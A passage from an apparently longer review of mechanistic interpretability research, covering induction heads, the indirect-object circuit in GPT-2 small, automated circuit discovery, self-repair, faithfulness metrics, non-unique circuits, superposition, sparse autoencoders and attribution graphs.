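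The team did not run ablations on their full-scale models. They estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing a model 1,000 times larger would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

The definition of an induction head also changed. In the two-layer models, researchers could identify one by its weights. In large models, Olsson and colleagues defined it by its behaviour, as any head that attends to the right place and promotes the right token when a random sequence repeats. Researchers then had to ask whether the same wiring produced this behaviour, whereas biologists had started with a wiring pattern and asked what it did.

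In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met this definition did more than copy. One attended to corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a text. Another gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. Literal copying may be a special case of a general rule, "find something similar and continue in the same way". But the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, against 0.89 for a head that copied literally, so the two were less alike than one would expect from their shared name.

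The same rule can make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there after induction heads formed.

### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

Copying is a simple behaviour, and the models that researchers understood best were toy models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, a real language model with 144 attention heads. They studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always prefers the correct answer, the indirect object "Mary", to "John".

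They worked backwards from the model's answer using *path patching*. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, then replaced the signal along one path in the first run with the corresponding signal from the second. If this changed the model's preference for "Mary", that path contributed to the answer. They found 26 attention heads of seven kinds.

| Heads | Number | What they do |
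|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Mark the name as repeated by matching the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
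| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers promote |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated, a form of self-repair |

The circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Induction heads attend here just as they do in repeated text, but the circuit uses their output to detect that "John" has occurred before, not to retrieve the token that followed it. The effect of the same operation on the model's behaviour therefore depends on which heads read its output.

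To measure faithfulness, the team kept these heads working normally and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences in which no name was repeated. In the full model, the logit for "Mary" exceeded that for "John" by 3.56 on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. The circuit's average difference was within 0.46 of this, so it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's difference. All the MLP layers stayed in place, so the 26 heads didn't produce this result by themselves. Later researchers have disputed how much such a score depends on the method of ablation.

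### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding those heads took many rounds of manual experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC.

1. Draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one can affect another directly.
2. Choose prompts for the task, and pair each one with an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information.
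3. Start at the output and work back towards the input. At each edge, replace the signal with the one from the altered prompt.
4. Measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. If removing the edge has increased this distance by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. When every edge has had its turn, the remaining edges are the circuit.

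The team tested ACDC on a task that other researchers had already analysed by hand, completing phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of the about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

The result depends on the threshold and can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose two heads both signal that "John" is a repeated name, and either signal is enough. The algorithm deletes the first head because removing it makes no difference, then keeps the second because removing both would destroy the behaviour. If it tested the heads in the reverse order, it would keep the first instead. The circuit it finds can therefore do the task but may leave out other parts the model uses to do it.

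ACDC also differs from a motif search because it starts from a task and returns one circuit, so researchers have to compare circuits across tasks or models to find out whether anything recurs.

### The same heads in a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made such a comparison in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found that the indirect-object circuit also occurs in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. They then studied a task that looks quite different, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects, such as an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and has to give the colour of one of them.

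About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. By chance, two circuits that each used a tenth of a model's heads would share only about a tenth of their heads. That baseline is too low, because some heads may matter for almost every task, and any two circuits would then share them. Motif researchers preserve degrees in their randomised networks for the same reason. A fairer test would compare the overlap between these two tasks with the overlap between many other pairs.

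The remaining difference was that the heads that suppress the wrong name in the indirect-object task were largely inactive in the colour task, where the model often chose the wrong colour from the list. Merullo and colleagues intervened on four heads to make them suppress the wrong colours, as these heads do with names. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent.

This "repair" is good evidence for composition, because the researchers used what they had learned about heads in one task to predict how to correct errors in another. It is weaker evidence for constancy, because the heads could do the same job in the second task but did so only after an intervention.

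Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison across training and model size in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked the circuits for several simple tasks, including the indirect-object task, across 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The types of attention head that each task needs appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their role to other heads, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A circuit diagram that names particular heads may therefore go out of date during training even if its description of the algorithm still holds.

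### What has held up in larger models

The existence of induction heads has held up well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences as they read them. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads made little or no difference. The largest model also got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to do part of the task.

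Later evidence gives less support to the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving a word's opposite. They ablated both kinds in 12 language models. Performance on tasks learned from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

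This doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much loss fell over a long text rather than accuracy on particular tasks. They also warned that the mechanism might change during training while their score stayed constant. But "in-context learning" often means learning a task from examples, and for that, induction heads now look more like an early stage than the main mechanism.

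Recent reviews differ in how far they trust universality. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "motifs" for circuits that recur across tasks and models, and treat universality as a hypothesis that circuit research might eventually prove. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also call it a hypothesis, and say it is unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the most serious safety problems. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call universality a fundamental premise of the field and argue that without it, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, since each network might solve the same task in its own way. Their review did not assess the quality of the studies it covers.

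*Zoom In* took the milder view that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers could still study a few important models, but would have to hope that those models stopped changing every year. The results of Tigges and colleagues fall between these positions. If the algorithm carries over from one model to the next but the heads do not, researchers know what to look for in a new model but still have to find the heads that implement it. Automated search reduces that work. However, the evidence comes from simple tasks in models with at most a few billion parameters, and a larger model may have several ways to do the same task.

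## 2023–2026: Tests of whether a model's circuits are separable and unique

If a model has several ways to do a task, removing them one at a time can make all of them look useless. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the answer. Ablating one leaves the output unchanged because the other still works. A researcher who tests each head separately will dismiss both, although ablating them together destroys the behaviour.

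An *interaction term* measures the problem:

I = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Here I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. I equals the sum of the drops from the two single ablations minus the drop from the double ablation, so it is the error in estimating the double ablation's drop by adding the two single drops.

| How the heads combine | Drop without the first | Drop without the second | Drop without both | I |
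|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The effects of single ablations add up correctly only in the first row. The third row corresponds to Wimsatt's electronic oscillator, where each component seems responsible for the whole effect.

Testing pairs of heads helps, and the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs. But these tests would miss a group of three interchangeable heads, and there are about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads. So it matters how often real models behave like the second row.

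### How much a model restores

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation, or *self-repair*, in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

For each layer, the researchers compared two quantities. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and run the later layers on the changed input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also removes an input that later layers may depend on.

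Later layers partly compensated for the loss in two ways. When the team ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

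The second response requires no backup component. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 70% of whatever the head added, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, even though no other component replaces its contribution. A small drop can therefore mean either that another component compensated for the ablation or that later layers were already cancelling most of the head's contribution.

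Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but it was partial and erratic. On some tokens, the model's prediction improved when they removed a head that had been helping.

They also found a cause that involves no other head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, a step called *layer normalisation*. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow slightly. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor increases the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop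 of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

Much of the rest came from small sets of neurons that had been lowering the correct token's score. In Llama-7B, the most active compensating neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, compensated for 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't ablate a fixed list of them along with the head.

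Both teams think circuit discovery can still work despite this repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the others. If one head has a direct effect of 2 and another has 0.1, a 70 per cent repair of the first still leaves 0.6, well above the second. The argument is weaker for borderline components, and it fails when the repair is complete, as in the two-head example.

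### Layers that undo each other's work

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that some self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of ablation, which puts a model into states that no input would produce. But Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar in intact models. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

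In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. At that similarity, the second of two equally large contributions cancels about a fifth of the first. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

To check that each layer was responding to the one before it, the team scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer counteracted it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network. The next layer cancelled some directions in the contribution almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

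Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones. For example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at "202" in "1,808,202", and the next might remove "hundred" and "thousand".

A researcher who interprets one layer's output alone may describe content that the next layer deletes. Grouping layers into pairs would not solve this, because the pattern runs through roughly the first two-thirds of each affected model and can link each pair to the next. Researchers have done much of their circuit work on GPT-2, one of the two model families without this pattern, so they may have been studying an unusually easy case.

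### What a score of 87 per cent measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness again, with small changes to the method that had given 87 per cent:

- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing a head's output with its output on one other prompt, instead of its average over many prompts, lowered the score. The difference was statistically clear when they ablated heads but not when they ablated edges.
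- Ablating the circuit's heads at no token position, instead of at every position where the circuit does not use them, also changed what counted as "outside". Treating all positions alike consistently lowered the score.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, and the method that best matched this description gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

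The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75 + 200)/2, or 138 per cent. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

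They do not conclude that circuits are arbitrary. Some choices have a right answer, since a circuit described by its edges should be tested on edges. Other choices determine what task the circuit has to perform. Setting a head's output to zero deletes everything it carries, including information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average across the prompts keeps that common information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

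Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs to show that the correct circuit depends on how ablation is defined. One model reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same in every text. The edge is essential if ablation means setting it to zero, but unnecessary if ablation means swapping in its value from another text. When the team used the same definition of ablation to search for the circuit and to determine the correct answer, all three search algorithms they tried recovered the circuit perfectly. Faithfulness scores from different ablation methods are therefore not comparable, but a circuit can still be right or wrong once the method is fixed.

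### Six circuits and three strict tests

A single score also has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied some by turning three common expectations into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: once the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model.
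- *Minimality*: every edge in the circuit matters more than edges added at random.

They applied the tests to six published circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing descriptions of Python functions, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
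| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The tests are strict, since a circuit that always scored 1 per cent below the full model would fail equivalence, though few people would call it a bad explanation. The minimality test removes edges one at a time, so both of the interchangeable heads in the opening example would fail it. But such redundancy can't explain the whole result, because Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively. The indirect-object circuit lost little faithfulness after about 20 per cent of its edges were removed, and the year circuit lost little after about half were removed.

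Passing is not conclusive either. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they detect no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss a real difference.

The circuits did much better in comparisons with random subnetworks. Those for indirect objects and years were significantly more faithful than random ones 90 per cent the size of the whole model. So the researchers who identified these circuits had found something real, although not its exact boundaries. This is roughly what one would expect of a nearly decomposable system, since the strict tests penalise a system for not being fully decomposable.

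### When both names appear twice

All these tests use the kind of prompt on which the circuit was found. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompt. Inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink makes both names occur twice, so the indirect-object circuit's rule of discarding the repeated name no longer picks out an answer. Adding another sentence about Mary makes her name occur three times.

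| Mentions of Mary | Full model's preference for "Mary" (logits) | Circuit's preference (logits) | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the changed prompts, the full model favours "Mary" less strongly, but still gives it more than three times the probability of "John" in the hardest case. The circuit's performance hardly drops, and on these prompts it is better than the full model's.

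Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes a path to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from any later "Mary", because the original prompts had no later "Mary". Running the circuit alone means ablating the paths outside it, so only John's repetition can reach those heads, which reveals the answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more to "John".

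The team then searched for circuits that explain the full model's behaviour on the new prompts. The circuits they found reused all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, plus 10 extra edges for each additional "Mary". The extra edges made the circuit worse at the task but more faithful to the model, and it recovered a little under 80 per cent of the model's preference.

The heads mostly kept their roles, which is encouraging for constancy. The complete overlap is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team started with the old circuit and added paths to it. But they also measured the effect of every other head in the model and found none that qualified as a new name mover.

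The simple algorithm, "discard the repeated name", held up less well than the heads. It describes what the circuit does on the original prompts but can't explain why the model still ranks "Mary" above the other name when both names repeat. Word order seems to be part of the reason, since the model does better when Mary is mentioned first and one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues left the rest to later work.

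### Joining two circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Philipp Mondorf, Sondre Wold and Barbara Plank (2024) examined whether circuits can be reused and combined, as composition requires. They studied a transformer that performs ten string-editing operations, such as reversing or repeating a sequence. Circuits for similar operations shared many nodes and could partly perform each other's operations. The team could also combine circuits with set operations, such as taking every node that belongs to either circuit, and the combined circuits had more complex abilities than the separate ones.

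Circuits that work separately may not work when combined. Researchers normally test a circuit with the rest of the model ablated, so they don't see how it responds to the parts of another circuit. If circuit P adds 1 to the right answer's score and circuit Q contains a neuron that cancels 70% of what P writes, the combined circuit adds only 0.3. A combined circuit that works is therefore evidence that such interference is weak.

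This evidence comes from a favourable case, though, because the operations have exact definitions and fit together by design. The order of the operations is a further difficulty. To reverse a string and then repeat it within a single pass, a model has to reverse in earlier layers and repeat in later ones. If it learned the two operations in the opposite order, merging their circuits would not connect them properly, and the model would need a second copy of one circuit or a different method.

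### Two correct circuits in one network

Suppose a small network has to output "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four hidden units, where [ ]₊ again sets negative totals to zero:

- h₁ = [a + b]₊
- h₂ = [a + b − 1]₊
- h₃ = [a − b]₊
- h₄ = [b − a]₊

The network computes y = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄) and outputs "yes" if y is above ¼.

The first two units, h₁ and h₂, count the active inputs and cancel the result if there are two. The last two, h₃ and h₄, check whether the inputs differ. If we delete h₃ and h₄, y is ½ when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the network makes no mistakes. The same is true if we delete h₁ and h₂. Each pair is a perfectly faithful circuit from which we can't remove anything, but the pairs share no units and use different algorithms.

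The two explanations predict the same outputs only for inputs of 0 and 1. For a = 2 and b = 0, the full network and the difference circuit output "yes", but the counting circuit outputs "no". For a = b = 0.5, the full network and the counting circuit output "yes", but the difference circuit outputs "no". A researcher who had found only one of the circuits would therefore be wrong about the network's output for some new input. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

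In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied trained networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a unique explanation either, since several algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

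This differs from what Prinz and colleagues found in the crab's stomach circuit, where many different circuits produced the same rhythm. Each animal still has one set of synapses and channels that researchers can measure. The model's network is already fixed and completely known, and the ambiguity is in how to describe it.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations need not be unique. An explanation may be enough for practical purposes if it lets researchers predict what a model will do and work out how to change it. For the four-unit network, reporting both circuits would give a complete and correct account. The problem arises when researchers stop searching at the first circuit that works and report it as "the" circuit. Stricter criteria, such as agreement on unusual inputs or under interventions on individual units, would rule out some alternatives, but nobody has shown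 that they always leave just one.

### How hard the search can be

Listing every candidate circuit works only for tiny networks, because a network with n units has 2^n subsets. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) asked whether an algorithm could avoid searching them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, they proved that many versions of the problem are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. For example, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can efficiently find the smallest circuit that preserves the output in every network.

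Some versions of the problem are harder still. A single run can check that a circuit gives the right output on one input, but checking that it does so on every possible input may require trying them all, and each extra on/off input unit doubles their number. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that restricting features such as circuit size, or accepting an approximate answer, often does not make the problem tractable.

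These worst-case results rule out a general-purpose method that is always both fast and right. A fast method could still find the smallest circuit most of the time, without anyone being able to certify it. Theorists typically prove that a problem is hard by constructing networks that encode difficult logical puzzles, and training may rarely produce such networks. An automated search such as ACDC can still return a useful circuit, but its users can't assume that no smaller one exists.

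Finding a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without is a more modest goal, and it can be easy. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits *quasi-minimal*. To find one, researchers can put the n units in any order and keep only the first k. The circuit works when k = n and fails when k = 0, so at some point adding one more unit turns a failing circuit into a working one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 units. The resulting circuit may include many unnecessary units, but it gives researchers a guaranteed place to start.

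### From evidence to mechanism

By 2026 some researchers thought the field's main weakness was in how it drew conclusions from its experiments. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit, whether a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. They also distinguish several claims that a single result can seem to support: that a model contains some information, that it uses the information, that a component affects the behaviour, and that the component performs a particular operation. An ablation can provide evidence that a component affects the behaviour without showing which operation it performs.

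The same problem arises in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect reflects disruption to other regions as well as the loss of the silenced region's own function. Ablation can therefore overstate a component's role, as well as understate it when self-repair occurs.

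Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on mice that is equivalent to the double ablation in the opening example. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other through the connection between them, which experiments on one half at a time could not have established.

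Hu and colleagues recommend dealing with non-uniqueness by looking for whatever stays the same when conditions change. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that an algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change. With the indirect-object prompts, however, the heads stayed the same and the simple algorithm failed. Researchers therefore can't know in advance whether the heads or the algorithm will be stable, and Hu and colleagues don't propose how many prompts, models or ablation methods an explanation should hold across before others rely on it.

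## 2022–2026: Other ways to divide a model into parts

Many researchers had already lost confidence in attention heads and neurons as units by the time Hu and colleagues recommended treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Heads and neurons are easy to find because a model's designers put them there, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that a head also plays many unrelated roles across different texts. In Wimsatt's terms, heads and neurons are a model's anatomy, and its functions may not correspond to them one-to-one, much as the control of blood sugar does not correspond one-to-one to the pancreas.

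### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120° apart:

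- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference. If A and B are present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects A and B at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the network detects none of them.

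The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.7 per cent of cases, but this rises to 50 per cent if each is present half the time.

Neither neuron represents only one feature. Ablating the first neuron by setting it to zero erases A, but it also lowers the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. A single ablation therefore affects several unrelated features, which is the difficulty Bechtel and Richardson saw in connectionist models.

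Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and interfere by +0.31. Because this interference is positive, setting negative readings to zero does not remove it.

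Layers with thousands of dimensions have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each feature can interfere only slightly with the others. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks. Even the toy models have some separable structure. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if the features use up a layer's whole capacity, as they nearly do in trained toy models, they fall into mutually perpendicular groups, and features in different groups don't interfere at all.

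### Recovering the features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of ingredients. Given a list of activations x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is a longer list of numbers called *latents*, the function σ keeps them non-negative and mostly zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

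‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S grows as the autoencoder uses more latents and λ sets how much this matters. In the triangle example, three latents with the directions A, B and C would rebuild any single feature using just one latent.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested some researchers' hope that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features. They examined whether the latents form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They took eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Others made it worse, because the smaller one already represented the same information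 in a different form.

A larger autoencoder could capture the missing features, but its latents can be combinations of simpler ones. When the team trained another autoencoder on the latents' own directions, it split many of them into parts. A latent for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length 1. With six latents, one for each colour and shape, a blue square needs two latents with a value of 1 each. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one, with a value of √2 (about 1.41). If S is the sum of the latents' values, the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours nine latents, although the model has only six features.

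Since the penalty causes part of the problem, these results don't show that models lack a canonical set of features. Jonas and Kording's methods also failed to find the adders and registers in a chip that had them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task. But a researcher who reports that a model "has a feature for Einstein" is describing one autoencoder's division of the model, and another autoencoder may divide it differently. Barez and colleagues also note that autoencoders are known to give unstable results across training runs with different random starting points.

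### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't explain how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, therefore trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates what a model's MLP layers do. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

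ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature values, and ŷ_ℓ imitates the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with the autoencoder, training rewards accuracy and penalises having many active features. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

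Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The team left out prompts on which the original was very confident, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to stand in for the original without correction.

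To study a single prompt, the team added *error nodes*, which supply whatever part of each MLP layer's output the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also froze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the layer normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. With these corrections, the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. This match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the outputs would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing and the error nodes supplied each MLP layer's entire output.

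The corrections make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has strength a_s × w, where a_s is the value of s and w is the weight from s to t. The total input to t is the sum of the strengths of its incoming edges. The resulting *attribution graph* shows how much each feature contributed to an answer. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show where their contributions come from.

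A full graph may have millions of edges. Automatic pruning typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes while losing 20 per cent of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate that the sum is about 92, while others use the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together, these two paths give 95. To test this account, the team reversed the "ends in 6" features in the original model, and its answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, when the same reasoning, now with 6 + 6, predicts 92. The experiments are stronger evidence for two paths than for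 any exact account of what each path computes.

The model can't go straight from the two digits to their sum, for a reason that follows from how its units work. Suppose one unit adds a contribution u from the first number and a contribution v from the second, and is active if the total is positive. To detect "the sum is 5", it has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

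If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the team found that features responding to particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, provide it. The architecture constrains this circuit much more tightly than an unsigned wiring diagram constrains a gene circuit.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show what determines where the heads attend. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows paths from the words that supply D, A and G but almost nothing from "National". The team suspects that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these interactions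 to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

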